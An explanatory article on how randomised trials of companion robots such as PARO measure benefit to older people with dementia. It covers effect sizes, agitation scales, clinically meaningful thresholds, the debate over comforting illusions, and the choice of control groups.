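# What trials of eldercare robots show about measuring whether AI companions benefit their users

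## Companion robots, their users and what "benefit" could mean

Companion robots are machines that people keep for company, much as they might keep a pet. They are a type of social robot, a physical robot built to interact with people socially, which may take the shape of an animal, a small humanoid or a talking device. The term AI companion is broader and covers any artificial system offered to users for company or emotional support, including chatbots. Since the early 2000s, nurses, psychologists and engineers have given companion robots to older people in care homes, hospitals and private homes, and have tried to measure whether the robots benefited them. Companion robots have a longer record of trials than any other kind of AI companion.

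### The robots and the people who receive them

Most of that record concerns PARO, a robot in the form of a baby harp seal. It weighs 2.7 kg, is 55 cm long, and has twelve touch sensors and others for light, sound and posture, according to *Therapeutic Seal Robot* by its inventor, the Japanese engineer Takanori Shibata (2016). PARO moves its head, flippers and tail, coos when someone strokes it, and can learn to respond to a name. Shibata offers it as a substitute for animal therapy in places where allergies, bites, infection or house rules keep live animals out. He began the work in 1993 and put the eighth generation on sale in Japan in 2005. In 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration certified PARO as a Class II medical device, the middle of its three risk classes. More than 6,000 were in use in over 30 countries according to JAXA's *PARO Robots* (2019), a profile on the website of Japan's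 space agency. The profile credits PARO with improving mood, pain and depression and with reducing the use of psychotropic drugs. These are the maker's own claims, and independent trials set out to test roughly the same effects.

The Joy for All cat and dog are much simpler and cheaper. They are battery-powered plush animals that purr or bark and move a little when someone pats them. Kabochan is a Japanese doll that looks like a small boy. It nods, sings and speaks short phrases. NAO is a two-legged humanoid a little over half a metre tall, with cameras, microphones and software for recognising faces and speech. A therapist can program it to lead exercises or games. Pepper, also a humanoid, is about the height of a child, rolls on wheels and carries a tablet on its chest. ElliQ looks more like a table lamp beside a screen. It sits in an older person's home and, without waiting for a command,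 starts conversations about the day, the news or a medicine that is due.

Most people in the trials are very old, and most have dementia. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026) covers 34 randomised trials of care robots in patients of any age. Fourteen enrolled older adults with dementia or milder cognitive impairment, and most of the rest enrolled children. Fourteen of the 34 took place in nursing homes and only two in the community or at home. An earlier review largely limited to older users, *Increasing efficiency and well-being?* (Haltaufderheide, Lucht and colleagues, 2023), found 39 comparative reports published between 2004 and 2021, with samples of 4 to 415 people and a median of 25. In the bigger care-home studies, residents were about 85 on average. Fewer studies enrolled older people living at home, and their samples were smaller. One placed a household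 robot called Hobbit with seven people who lived alone. Haltaufderheide and colleagues note that people who dislike such machines tend not to volunteer, so the samples lean towards people who already view them favourably.

Asking people how they are is unreliable when they have dementia. A loneliness questionnaire might ask how often someone has felt left out over the past month. To answer, the person has to understand the question, remember the month, form a judgement about it and choose among graded replies. Dementia damages memory, language and judgement, and some people with it do not recognise their own symptoms. People in the early stages can often answer a short question about how they feel at that moment. In later stages, researchers usually turn to a proxy report, a rating of the person's state by someone else, such as a nurse or a relative. Trials with older people who live at home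 and have no dementia do not face this difficulty, which is one reason the two groups of studies measure such different things.

### What a randomised trial measures

A resident may grow calmer in the month after a robot arrives because an infection cleared up, a doctor changed a drug, or staff happened to pick her for the study in an unusually bad week. About a third of the reports that Haltaufderheide and colleagues gathered are before-and-after studies, and most of those cannot separate such causes from the robot's effect. Testimony has the same weakness. *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents* (Abbott, Orr and colleagues, 2019) reviewed interviews and observations alongside trials. Residents and staff described pet robots as helping with loneliness, depression and quality of life, though some people disliked them. When the reviewers pooled the trials, they found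 no statistically significant effect on any of those three outcomes.

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people at random to receive the robot or join a comparison group. With enough participants, the two groups start out alike on average in how ill, sociable or restless they are, and in ways that nobody recorded. If the groups then differ at the end by more than chance would readily produce, the most likely explanation is the difference in treatment. However, the treatment is everything that came with the robot, which often includes a member of staff who brings it and sits with the person for half an hour. Some trials, called cluster-randomised trials, assign whole care homes to one condition or the other, because residents in the comparison group could otherwise come across the robot in shared spaces.

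Trials use different scales, so reviewers convert each result into an effect size, which expresses the gap between the groups in units of the ordinary spread between people. Most reviews in this field use Hedges *g* or something very close to it. For a scale on which high scores are bad, such as one for agitation (restless, repetitive, verbally disruptive or aggressive behaviour), the formula is

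*g* = *J* × (*M*₂ − *M*₁) / *S*

where *M*₁ is the average score of the robot group, *M*₂ is that of the comparison group, and *S* is the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals scatter around their own group's average:

*S* = √{[(*n*₁ − 1)*s*₁² + (*n*₂ − 1)*s*₂²] / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ − 2)}

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their standard deviations. The factor *J*, approximately 1 − 3/[4(*n*₁ + *n*₂) − 9], shrinks the result slightly because small samples otherwise exaggerate it.

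Suppose 50 residents spend time with a robot and 50 do not. At the end, the robot group averages 45 points for agitation and the comparison group 50, with a standard deviation of 10 in each. The 5-point gap is half a standard deviation, and with *J* at 0.99, *g* is 0.50. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average resident in the robot group is calmer than about 69% of the comparison group. Kim and Jeon follow the convention of labelling values from 0.20 small, from 0.50 moderate and from 0.80 large. These labels don't show whether a resident or a nurse would notice the change.

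A different hundred residents would have produced a somewhat different figure. The 95% confidence interval shows this uncertainty as a range of average effects compatible with the data. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated the interval in the same way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. In the invented trial the interval runs from roughly 0.10 to 0.89, so the data favour some benefit but leave its size very uncertain. Many robot studies are closer in size to a trial with ten residents in each group. With groups that small and the same averages, *g* would be 0.48 and the interval would run from about −0.41 to 1.37, which is compatible with harm as well as with a very large benefit.

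Abbott and colleagues pooled trials of PARO for agitation and estimated an effect of −0.32, with an interval from −0.61 to −0.04, where negative values mean that agitation fell. The whole interval is below zero, but its upper end is close enough to zero that the true effect could be negligible. The interval also accounts only for chance. If the nurses who filled in the forms hoped that PARO would work, their hope would shift both the estimate and the interval, and the interval's width would not reveal this bias.

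### Three meanings of benefit

The statistic *g* can be calculated from any numerical measure. Whether a higher *g* means that someone is better off depends on what well-being is, and philosophers have three main accounts of it. Robert Sparrow's *Robots in aged care* (2015) applies them to care homes.

The simplest account of benefit is that a person benefits by feeling better. Sparrow agrees that happiness matters but thinks it can't be all there is to welfare, because then a care home could treat its residents well by strapping them to their beds and keeping them on a morphine drip.

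Perhaps, then, a person benefits when she gets what she wants. This is different from believing that she has it. A man who wants his daughter to visit does not get what he wants if he merely thinks she came. But people adjust their wishes to fit their circumstances, so a resident who has stopped hoping for visitors may report that she has everything she wants.

For that reason many philosophers prefer a list of goods that improve a life whether or not the person asks for them or notices their absence, such as health, freedom from pain, friendship and human contact. Sparrow adds two he considers essential, recognition and respect. Recognition means enjoying social relations in which others acknowledge you as a particular person and a valued member of a community, and respect means that your aims count equally with other people's. He imagines a fully automated home full of laughter, where residents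 chat happily with robot companions and no outsider has visited for five years. He thinks these residents are badly off without knowing it. He also thinks that even someone with severe dementia has a better life when she has real relationships, whether or not she is aware of them.

The same trial result can count as a benefit on one account and not on another. Suppose a woman who used to shout now spends every afternoon with a robotic seal and shouts less, and the nurse who used to sit with her has gone to help elsewhere. She probably feels better, but she has lost some human contact, and whether she got what she wanted depends on whether she would rather have had the nurse. Trials are much better at detecting that she is calmer than that she has lost contact. Kim and Jeon sorted trial outcomes into seven domains: neuropsychiatric symptoms, quality of life, depression, agitation, stress and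 pain, social-communicative skills, and cognitive function. Some quality-of-life scales touch on relationships, but no domain is devoted to how much time residents spend with other people or whether they would have chosen the robot over a visitor. The results for social-communicative skills come only from trials with autistic children.

### Comfort that rests on a mistake

The best-known objection to companion robots is that they give people only the illusion of being cared for. Sparrow first raised it in 2002, in *The march of the robot dogs*, and developed it with Linda Sparrow, an aged-care consultant, in *In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006). They argue that robots can only imitate friendship and concern, so anyone who feels loved or cared for by a robot is mistaken about what it is. Most people, they say, want to be cared for, not merely to believe that they are. They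 support this with a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which most of us would refuse to swap our lives for a machine's convincing illusion of a better one. They conclude that comfort that depends on the mistake does not really improve a person's well-being. They also call such comfort a harm, and consider it unethical to set out to produce it, even for the person's own happiness, because this treats her as an object to be managed.

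They concede that, other things being equal, it is better for people to be happy than sad. In a footnote, they also allow that someone with no illusions about a robot might simply enjoy it, but they compare this to the pleasure of an interesting view from the window and doubt that it would do much lasting good. Apart from their worry about deception, they expect managers to replace staff with robots, whatever the designers intend, because staff make up 75–80% of operating costs in Australian high-care homes.

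Parts of this argument can be tested, including the premise that the comfort depends on a false belief. Some people do hold such beliefs. In AusDoc's *‘Are we deliberately deceiving patients?’*, the researcher Wei Qi Koh describes cases in which people thought a robotic pet had died when its battery ran out. But adults with no cognitive impairment, including some who know how the machines work, also stroke and talk to robot pets as if they were alive. Rodogno (2016), in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, rejects the charge of sentimentality by drawing on long-standing work in the philosophy of fiction on why people feel for characters they know are invented. If a robot can move someone as a novel does, her comfort need not depend on a false belief. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), however, argue in *We Need To Talk About Deception* that a robot's appearance and behaviour can create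 an illusion of sentience, which encourages misplaced trust and unsuitable uses with vulnerable people.

The main reply accepts that some users are deceived but denies that this settles the matter. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argues that carers should normally treat people as autonomous, but should also consider what each person can still understand, and that good care may therefore include some deception. Human carers already use it. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) discusses the "therapeutic lies" of dementia care, such as telling a person who asks for a long-dead parent that "they'll come tomorrow". Coeckelbergh also rejects the idea that human care is real and robot care is fake, since stroking a robot is as physical as any other contact and can draw other people in. He worries more about disengagement. PARO can bring residents together around a table, but it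 can also absorb one of them so completely that she withdraws from the rest.

The reply is strongest where the robot relieves distress. Freedom from pain is on Sparrow's own list of goods, and a frightened woman who calms down with a seal in her lap benefits on all three accounts, whatever she takes the seal to be. The reply gives much weaker support to the claim that a robot has cured someone's loneliness if she feels less alone only because she thinks the robot cares about her. A fall in agitation and a fall in loneliness are therefore different kinds of evidence, even when the effect sizes are identical. To find out what older people want, the Sparrows propose asking them, after giving them full information and a choice between robots and realistic alternatives, such as shorter visits from a human carer. They argue that a choice between a robot and nobody would misrepresent the options.

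Researchers follow the same steps to measure any kind of benefit. They choose a scale that turns a state of welfare, such as a resident's distress, into a number. The resident, a nurse who knows about the robot, or a stranger watching a video then does the scoring. The researchers compare the scores of residents who had the robot with those of residents who had a plush toy, a reading session or nothing extra. They may do this during a visit, after ten weeks, or a month after the robot has gone. Their analysis may or may not account for residents who live in the same care home or die before the trial ends. Finally, reviewers pool the result with those of other studies, and so far no pooled benefit has proved robust.

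## How agitation is scored, and how large a change matters

In most trials that measure agitation, a nurse or care assistant reports how often a resident did certain things over the past days or weeks. The best-known list of these behaviours is the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory (CMAI), which the psychologist Jiska Cohen-Mansfield developed for nursing homes in the 1980s. Twelve of its 29 behaviours are aggressive, including hitting, biting, screaming and throwing things. Some are restless, such as pacing or trying to leave the building, and some mainly wear other people out, such as complaining, repeating a question or repeatedly asking for help. The rest include hoarding, making strange noises and making sexual advances. Oberdhan, Palsgrove and colleagues (2024) point out in *Care partner evaluation of the behaviors in the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory* that the list was originally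 for professional carers in institutions, whereas relatives provide most dementia care.

The rater scores each of the 29 behaviours by how often it occurred over the previous two weeks: 1 for never, 2 for less than once a week, 3 for once or twice a week, 4 for several times a week, 5 for once or twice a day, 6 for several times a day, and 7 for several times an hour. The total is the sum of these ratings, so it can range from 29, for someone who does none of these things, to 203. Meunier, Creel and colleagues (2024), in *Defining a clinically meaningful within-patient change threshold for the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory*, analysed 898 people with Alzheimer's disease who had entered drug trials because of their agitation. Their totals averaged 73.8 at the start and ranged from 35 to 140.

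The steps between the ratings are very uneven. If a man goes from shouting three times an hour through a twelve-hour day to shouting four times a day, he shouts about 450 fewer times in a fortnight, and his rating falls by one point, from 7 to 6. A woman who goes from one shout in a fortnight to none in the next also improves by one point, from 2 to 1.

Two shorter scales come from the CMAI. The short form (CMAI-SF) merges the 29 behaviours into 14 and offers five frequencies instead of seven, again for the past two weeks, so totals run from 14 to 70. Meunier and colleagues treat it as a distinct tool, and a threshold derived from the full version does not apply to it. The largest PARO trial, in Australian care homes, used the CMAI-SF and found no significant difference from usual care. The Brief Agitation Rating Scale (BARS) keeps ten of the original behaviours and all seven frequencies,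 so totals run from 10 to 70. Although both scales have a maximum of 70, a score of 40 means something different on each.

The Neuropsychiatric Inventory (NPI) is broader, with an interviewer asking a carer about twelve symptoms, including delusions, anxiety, apathy, disturbed sleep and agitation, usually over the past month. If a screening question shows that the person has a symptom, the carer rates its frequency from 1 (rarely) to 4 (very often) and its severity from 1 (mild) to 3 (severe), and the interviewer multiplies the two. Each symptom can score up to 12 points, and the whole inventory up to 144. Mild agitation that occurs very often (4 × 1) scores 4, the same as moderate agitation that occurs sometimes (2 × 2). The total can fall by 8 points because someone's hallucinations have stopped, even if their agitation is unchanged, so a trial of agitation needs the score for that symptom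 by itself.

These rating periods are all much longer than the time a resident spends with a robot. Two half-hour sessions a week take up 2 of the 336 hours in two weeks. If the robot calmed a resident only while she held it, her CMAI total would hardly change. A clear fall in her score on any of these scales means that the rater thought she was calmer for much of the time she spent without the robot.

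### The same eleven points

Mrs Hall is an invented resident who shows ten of the 29 behaviours on the list. The table gives her ratings before a trial and two possible sets of ratings afterwards.

| Behaviour | Before | After, outcome A | After, outcome B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hitting | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Grabbing onto people | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Cursing or verbal aggression | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Screaming | 3 | 1 | 3 |
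| Pacing, aimless wandering | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Trying to get to a different place | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| General restlessness | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Repetitive sentences or questions | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Constant unwarranted requests for help | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Complaining | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| The other 19 behaviours, all "never" | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Total | 69 | 58 | 58 |

A woman's agitation score can fall by 11 points through different changes in behavior. She may stop hitting, grabbing, cursing and screaming, which makes the people who wash and dress her safer. Or she may still hit someone several times a week but now seldom ask for anything.

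Clinicians do not regard such outcomes as equal. *Physician and professional caregiver perspectives on meaningful change in agitation behaviors* (Smith, Talon and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 American doctors and 15 professional carers, nearly all of them registered nurses, about the CMAI scores of nine real patients before and after 12 weeks in a drug trial. Asked which behaviours mattered most, 12 of the 30 named hurting oneself or others and 11 named cursing or verbal aggression. Thirteen put negativism (a habit of finding fault with everything) among the least important, and 11 put complaining there, but the CMAI gives all of these behaviours the same weight.

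A total score can also hide opposite changes. One of the nine patients became less restless and tried to leave less often, but handled things inappropriately far more often, and the total fell by a single point. Only 2 of the 18 clinicians who looked at this case thought the change was clinically meaningful, and one of them was a nurse who had noticed that the wandering had stopped. A neurologist thought the patient had exchanged one problem for another. None of the 30 clinicians used the CMAI in their own practice, because they found it too cumbersome.

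### How many points matter

A trial with enough participants can detect a difference too small for anyone to notice. Researchers therefore try to estimate the minimal clinically important difference, the smallest change in a score that matters to patients or clinicians, but they have no agreed method for doing so. The usual method compares scores on the scale with a simple overall judgement, called an anchor. If a clinician judges some patients "minimally improved", the average drop in those patients' scores is an estimate of the smallest change that matters. Another method uses half a standard deviation of the scores as a rule of thumb, without any judgement about patients. Researchers can also describe a change to experts and ask whether it would be worth having.

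*Three approaches to determining clinically meaningful benefit on the Cohen‐Mansfield Agitation Inventory* (Liu, Ivenso and colleagues, 2025) applied all three methods to data from a trial of risperidone in Australian and New Zealand nursing homes and a British trial of mirtazapine. In the risperidone trial, clinicians rated the severity of each patient's agitation at every visit. When this rating improved by one category between visits one or four weeks apart, the CMAI total fell by an average of 4.8 points. Using carers' ratings, the average fall was 3.7 points. The clinicians and carers also judged how much each patient had changed since the trial began, 4 to 12 weeks earlier. A judgement of "minimal improvement" corresponded to a fall of about 10 points for clinicians and 11 for carers. Liu and colleagues therefore propose that a clinically meaningful benefit is a fall of 4 points over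 periods of up to a month and 11 points over one to three months. The half-standard-deviation rule gave thresholds between 7.6 and 11.4 points.

The lower of the two figures has weaker support. Individual patients' changes varied around the average of −4.8 with a standard deviation of 15, and CMAI scores did not distinguish patients whose carers rated them as improved by one category from those rated as not improved.

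Liu and colleagues surveyed 55 dementia specialists, mostly British psychiatrists. On average, 83% of them thought a described improvement of 4 points noticeable, compared with 67% for 2 points and 62% for 6 points. The percentages don't rise steadily with the size of the improvement because the type of behaviour also mattered. 96% thought a 4-point fall in verbal aggression noticeable in a patient who paced and could not settle, but only half thought a 6-point fall in verbal aggression noticeable in a patient who was sexually disinhibited.

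Meunier and colleagues arrive at a much higher threshold of −20 points, with a plausible range of −15 to −25. They used data from three trials of brexpiprazole, which in 2023 became the first drug approved in the US for agitation in Alzheimer's dementia. The drug's developers, Otsuka and Lundbeck, funded the analysis, employed four of its seven authors and took part in the decision to publish. They also funded the interviews by Smith and colleagues, in which 15 of 26 clinicians called a fall of 5 points clinically meaningful and all 26 said the same of falls of 14 or more.

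Much of the difference between −11 and −20 comes from how each paper defines a meaningful change. Liu and colleagues looked for the smallest improvement a clinician would recognise. Meunier and colleagues chose −20 because it matches a two-category improvement or a clinician's rating of "much improved". Their figures for a one-category or minimal improvement run from −10.6 to −13.5, close to Liu's. The length of the period also matters, since a clinician who judges change over three months has to remember how the patient was at the beginning.

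How large a change matters also depends on the patient's starting score. In Liu's analysis, each extra point on the CMAI at the start added about 0.3 points to the change associated with minimal improvement, so a patient who began 20 points higher needed to improve by about 6 points more. Mao (2015) found the same pattern for the NPI-Q, a short questionnaire version of the NPI, which ten nurses completed for 45 residents with dementia over six months. The smallest change in symptom severity that mattered was about 3 points overall, 3.6 for the residents with the worst symptoms and 2.4 for those with the mildest.

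The last reason for the spread is that the thresholds serve different purposes. Meunier and colleagues want to know whether one particular patient has responded to treatment, and for that the change has to be larger than the error in the scale. They estimate the error by comparing two ratings of patients who, in their clinicians' opinion, had not changed. If *r* is the agreement between the two ratings (1 would be perfect) and *S* is the standard deviation of scores at the start, the typical error in one rating is

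*E* = *S* × √(1 − *r*)

and the smallest change in one person that is unlikely to be error alone is

1.96 × √2 × *E*

The formula includes √2 because the change depends on two ratings, each with its own error, and 1.96 because that is the multiplier for 95% confidence. Across the three trials the result was 11.8 points, which implies an error of about 4.3 points in a single rating. If Mrs Hall's total falls by 4 points, or even by 11, the two totals alone are not enough to be confident that she has changed.

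Errors largely cancel out in the average of a big group, so a trial can detect an average difference of 4 points quite reliably, but such a difference is hard to interpret. If residents with a robot lose 16 points over 12 weeks and residents in usual care lose 12, both groups have improved by more than 11 points, but the robot accounts for only 4 points of its group's improvement. Scores often fall in comparison groups, partly because people tend to enter trials when their behaviour is at its worst. In the brexpiprazole trials, even patients whose severity rating had not changed lost 6 points on average. The remaining 4 points might mean that every resident with a robot was 4 points calmer than they would otherwise have been, which few people would notice, or equally that one resident in five was 20 points calmer and the robot did nothing for the rest. Reporting how many people in each group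 passed the within-person threshold helps to separate these cases, and the second would be much more useful for a care home to know about when deciding whom to offer a robot.

### Two trials of PARO

Nina Jøranson and colleagues ran a trial in eastern Norway in 2013 and 2014 and published it in 2015. They randomised ten nursing-home units, with 60 residents in total, to group sessions with PARO or to usual care. The residents were 62 to 95 years old, and all had a diagnosis of dementia or a score below 25 out of 30 on a standard test of memory and orientation. In the PARO units, local nurses trained by the researchers led half-hour sessions in a separate room twice a week for 12 weeks. The researchers measured agitation on the BARS and depression on the Cornell Scale for Depression in Dementia, which runs from 0 to 38. They recorded both at the start, at the end of the sessions and three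 months later.

The two groups did not differ significantly on either scale at the end of the sessions, but they did three months later. Agitation had fallen among the PARO residents and risen among the others, and the changes differed by 5.5 points (confidence interval 0.06 to 10.97, *p* = 0.048). For depression, the difference was 3.9 points (confidence interval 0.4 to 7.3).

If the estimate is right, the effect is not trivial. A resident's BARS score falls by 5 points when she goes from pacing several times a day to never pacing. But the interval almost touches zero, and the timing is hard to explain, since one would expect sessions with a robot to help most while they are going on. Perhaps the nurses learned something about the residents that they kept using, or perhaps the effect builds slowly. Chance is at least as good an explanation. The researchers compared the groups on two scales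 at two times. If PARO did nothing and the four comparisons were independent, at least one would come out significant about 19% of the time. They were not independent, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower. The result is also partly due to the decline of the residents in usual care, who may have got worse for reasons peculiar to their units. Even if the effect is real, it came late by the standards of Liu's specialists. Among those who understood the question, between 6% and 46%, depending on the case, thought an improvement worthwhile if it took 12 weeks to appear. They may have been thinking of drugs, though, and a long wait is easier to accept with a robot seal, which has fewer side effects.

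The abstract of the Norwegian trial gives the agitation estimate as −5.51 and its interval as 0.06 to 10.97, so the signs are inconsistent. The text still makes clear which group improved. A similar error in the report of an American trial by Petersen and colleagues (2017) leaves the main result in doubt.

Petersen and colleagues randomised 61 people with dementia to 12 weeks with PARO or to a control group, and measured anxiety on the Rating Anxiety in Dementia scale (RAID) and depression on the Cornell scale. Higher scores are worse on both. Kim and Jeon found, when they extracted the data, that the published table gives each change as the score afterwards minus the score before. Anxiety scores changed by +2.5 in the PARO group and +0.55 in the control group, and depression scores by +2.81 and +0.78. Taken literally, these figures mean that anxiety and depression worsened more in the PARO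 group. The paper's abstract reports that scores increased in the treatment group, but its conclusion reports that stress and anxiety decreased.

The *p*-values cannot show whether the difference in anxiety favours PARO. With the standard errors in the table (0.6 and 0.2 for anxiety), the gap of 1.95 points is about 3.1 times its standard error, which matches the reported *p* of 0.003, but reversing all the signs would give the same result. The other results do not settle the question either. Doses of pain and behavioural medication fell in the PARO group, which is consistent with a benefit, but residents on lower doses could also have become more anxious. Skin conductance rose, but people sweat more both when they are distressed and when they are pleasantly excited.

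Kim and Jeon took the figures to be the sizes of decreases, which is probably what Petersen and colleagues meant. When Kim and Jeon repeated their analyses without the trial, the only statistically significant benefit in their review, for neuropsychiatric symptoms, was no longer significant. *Pet-Assisted Therapy for Delirium and Agitation in Hospitalized Patients with Neurocognitive Impairment* (2023) instead lists the scores as increases in the PARO group, without noting that an increase would mean worse symptoms. It also lists the trial as not having investigated agitation, which is correct because RAID measures anxiety. Kim and Jeon nevertheless included the trial's RAID scores in their pooled result for agitation.

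### Whose problem agitation is

Liu and colleagues asked their specialists whether each of nine improvements in agitation would be worthwhile if it made no difference to carers' distress or workload. For eight of the nine, most said no. When the same improvement also brought carers a small amount of relief, between 82% and 94% said yes.

The clinicians in the interviews by Smith and colleagues drew a similar distinction. Of those who discussed the 5-point fall, 6 of 16 thought it would be meaningful to the patient, and 16 of 22 thought it would be meaningful to the family or carers. These are small numbers of doctors and nurses guessing what patients feel, and nobody asked people with dementia.

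*A Confirmatory and an Exploratory Factor Analysis of the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory* (Cesana, Poptsi and colleagues, 2023) gives the International Psychogeriatric Association's consensus definition of agitation, in which the behaviour goes with emotional distress and is severe enough to impair relationships, social life or daily activities. But a rater using the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory (CMAI) reports only how often the behaviour happens. Some items also depend on the rater's point of view. For example, if a resident calls for help every hour because her hip hurts, a nurse would rate her requests as "unwarranted" only if the nurse did not know about the pain.

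Outcome B in the table can have several causes. Mrs Hall may have stopped asking questions because she is content with the robot seal in her lap. She may be drowsy from a new drug or an untreated infection, or she may have learned that nobody comes. In each case her total is 58 and the afternoon nurse has an easier shift.

The NPI does better here because apathy is one of its twelve symptoms, but its total can still mislead. If Mrs Hall's agitation score falls from 8 to 0 and her apathy score rises from 0 to 8, her total stays the same. The Behavioral Activity Rating Scale separates calm from sedation directly. It shares the initials BARS with the Brief Agitation Rating Scale, and Kim and Jeon mistakenly name it as the scale used in the Norwegian trial. A clinician rates the patient from 1 (difficult or impossible to rouse) through 4 (quiet and awake) to 7 (violent). A low score on this scale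 is a bad result, whereas a resident who slept for two weeks would have a perfect score on the Brief Agitation Rating Scale.

Some evidence suggests that when agitation falls in robot trials, sedation or apathy is not the cause. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, a review of technology in dementia care, covers a second report from the Norwegian trial. Residents with severe dementia in the PARO group kept a stable quality of life and used less psychotropic medication, so drugs are unlikely to explain their lower agitation scores. In a British trial of the Joy for All animals that Kim and Jeon include, carers' ratings of apathy fell along with their ratings of anxiety and depression. Both are secondary results, and the second depends on carers' judgement.

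Relief for staff is a benefit, and residents may share in it, since a nurse who has not been hit that morning is likely to be more patient. But a trial can measure it separately from the direct benefit to residents. On the NPI-Q, the nurse gives one score for the severity of the resident's symptoms and another for her own distress. Mao estimates that the smallest change that matters is about 3 points for severity and between 3 and 4 for distress. A trial in which distress fell by 5 points and severity by 1 would provide good evidence that the robot helped the nurses, but very little that it helped the residents.

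## What the robot is compared with

The treatment in a trial includes everything that comes with the robot. A resident given a robot seal may grow calmer because of the visitor who brings it, its novelty, its soft weight in her lap or the way it responds when she strokes it. Researchers can separate the effects of these parts only if the comparison group gets some of them but not others.

The most common comparison group in this field receives only its usual care. The difference between the groups is then the effect of everything the robot group received, including the visit and the novelty. An active control group instead gets something similar in time and attention, such as a toy, a reading session or a visit from a dog. If the toy is the same seal with its robotics disabled, both groups have the visit and the fur, so any difference between them comes from the robot's movements, sounds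 and responses to touch. Comparing the robot with a dog or a reading group tests whether another activity would have been a better use of the same time.

With three groups, researchers can divide the total effect. Let *U*, *T* and *P* be the average scores under usual care, with the disabled toy and with the working robot. Then

*P* − *U* = (*T* − *U*) + (*P* − *T*)

where *T* − *U* is what a visit and a soft object achieve, and *P* − *T* is what the robotics add. The added part is often small, and small differences take many more people to detect. For an 80% chance of finding a true difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, a trial needs about 16/*d*² people in each group. For a difference of 0.5 that is 64 people. If the toy alone produces half of the effect, only 0.25 is left for the robotics, and the trial needs 256 people in each group. The median study, with its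 25 people, falls far short of either.

Perhaps for this reason, few trials include a toy. Lu, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, list 13 reports of randomised trials. Four of the reports, covering only two trials, include a soft-toy group. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* describes a Japanese study, in 12 units of six group homes, that had no untreated group. The researchers thought earlier studies had already supported PARO well enough, so they compared one hour-long session with the seal each week against three. That design can show whether more PARO is better than less, but not whether any PARO is better than none.

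### PARO, a disabled PARO and usual care

The largest trial of a companion robot compared it with both a toy and usual care. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, recruited 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes within 100 km of Brisbane. They randomised nine homes to PARO, the robotic seal (138 residents), ten to a plush toy (140) and nine to usual care (137). The toy was a PARO with its robotic features disabled. Shibata, PARO's inventor, lent the researchers five seals, and a government research council paid for the trial.

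Residents in the PARO and toy groups had 15 minutes with their seal on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays for ten weeks, between 1 and 5 p.m., when agitation tends to be highest. A research assistant handed over the seal with the same short script each time, left the resident to do as they liked with it, and came back to collect it. According to Moyle and colleagues, a person had led the sessions in all earlier PARO studies, so nobody could separate the effect of the seal from that of the person. The PARO group received an average of 25.8 of the 30 possible sessions, and the toy group received 24.1.

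The research assistants filmed each resident before the trial began and in weeks 1, 5, 10 and 15. Week 15 was five weeks after the sessions had stopped. Each film covered a 15-minute session and the 15 minutes before it, or, in the usual-care homes, any half-hour of the afternoon. Coders measured how much of the time residents looked at the seal, talked, showed pleasure or anger, or behaved in an agitated way, then subtracted the figure for the 15 minutes before the session from the figure for the session. Care staff also filled in the CMAI-SF.

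The table gives the estimated differences between groups over the ten weeks, with 95% confidence intervals. The first four rows show the division into *T* − *U* and *P* − *T*. Positive numbers mean more of the outcome named in the row.

| Measure | PARO against usual care | Toy against usual care | PARO against toy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reduction in agitation (video) | 3.33 (0.86 to 5.79) | 2.05 (−0.48 to 4.57) | 1.28 (−1.66 to 4.21) |
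| Pleasure (video) | 1.12 (0.29 to 1.94) | 0.32 (−0.45 to 1.10) | 0.79 (−0.15 to 1.74) |
| Neutral expression (video) | −3.09 (−5.72 to −0.45) | −3.58 (−5.91 to −1.26) | 0.50 (−1.86 to 2.86) |
| Agitation (CMAI-SF) | −1.89 (−5.81 to 2.02) | −0.90 (−5.92 to 4.11) | −0.99 (−5.76 to 3.78) |
| Looking at the seal (video) | no seal | no seal | 13.06 (9.06 to 17.05) |
| Talking (video) | no seal | no seal | 3.61 (0.81 to 6.40) |

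PARO clearly held residents' attention better than the toy, with effect sizes of 0.61 for looking and 0.29 for talking. By week 10 the looking score was 20.8 in the PARO group and 8.5 in the toy group. Residents also stroked and handled PARO a little more than the toy, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The videos don't clearly show that PARO's robotics reduced agitation. PARO differed significantly from usual care and the toy did not, but the direct difference between PARO and the toy was 1.28, with an interval that includes zero. About three-fifths of PARO's advantage over usual care (2.05 of 3.33) also appeared with the toy. The whole advantage was small, with an effect size of 0.12. If scores follow a bell curve, the average resident with PARO was calmer than about 55% of residents in usual care.

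No two groups differed significantly on the CMAI-SF, perhaps because staff and video coders were judging different stretches of the resident's time. The result is weak evidence in either direction because many care staff left the form blank or half finished. Moyle and colleagues report average changes for only 67, 70 and 72 residents in the three groups, about half of those enrolled. They filled gaps with each resident's last recorded score and acknowledge that this may have hidden real differences.

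Even so, a clear result on the CMAI-SF would have been stronger evidence than the videos. Moyle and colleagues registered the trial a month before it began, in the Australian New Zealand Clinical Trials Registry (ANZCTR, *Effect of an interactive therapeutic robotic animal on engagement, mood states, agitation*, 2014). The entry lists the CMAI-SF as the measure of agitation and the videos as the measure of engagement, although its timetable for the CMAI-SF confusingly refers to the filmed sessions. They planned for enough residents to detect a 25% fall in agitation, which is about 7.5 points from the average starting score of about 30. The estimated difference was 1.9 points between PARO and usual care, and 1.0 between PARO and the toy.

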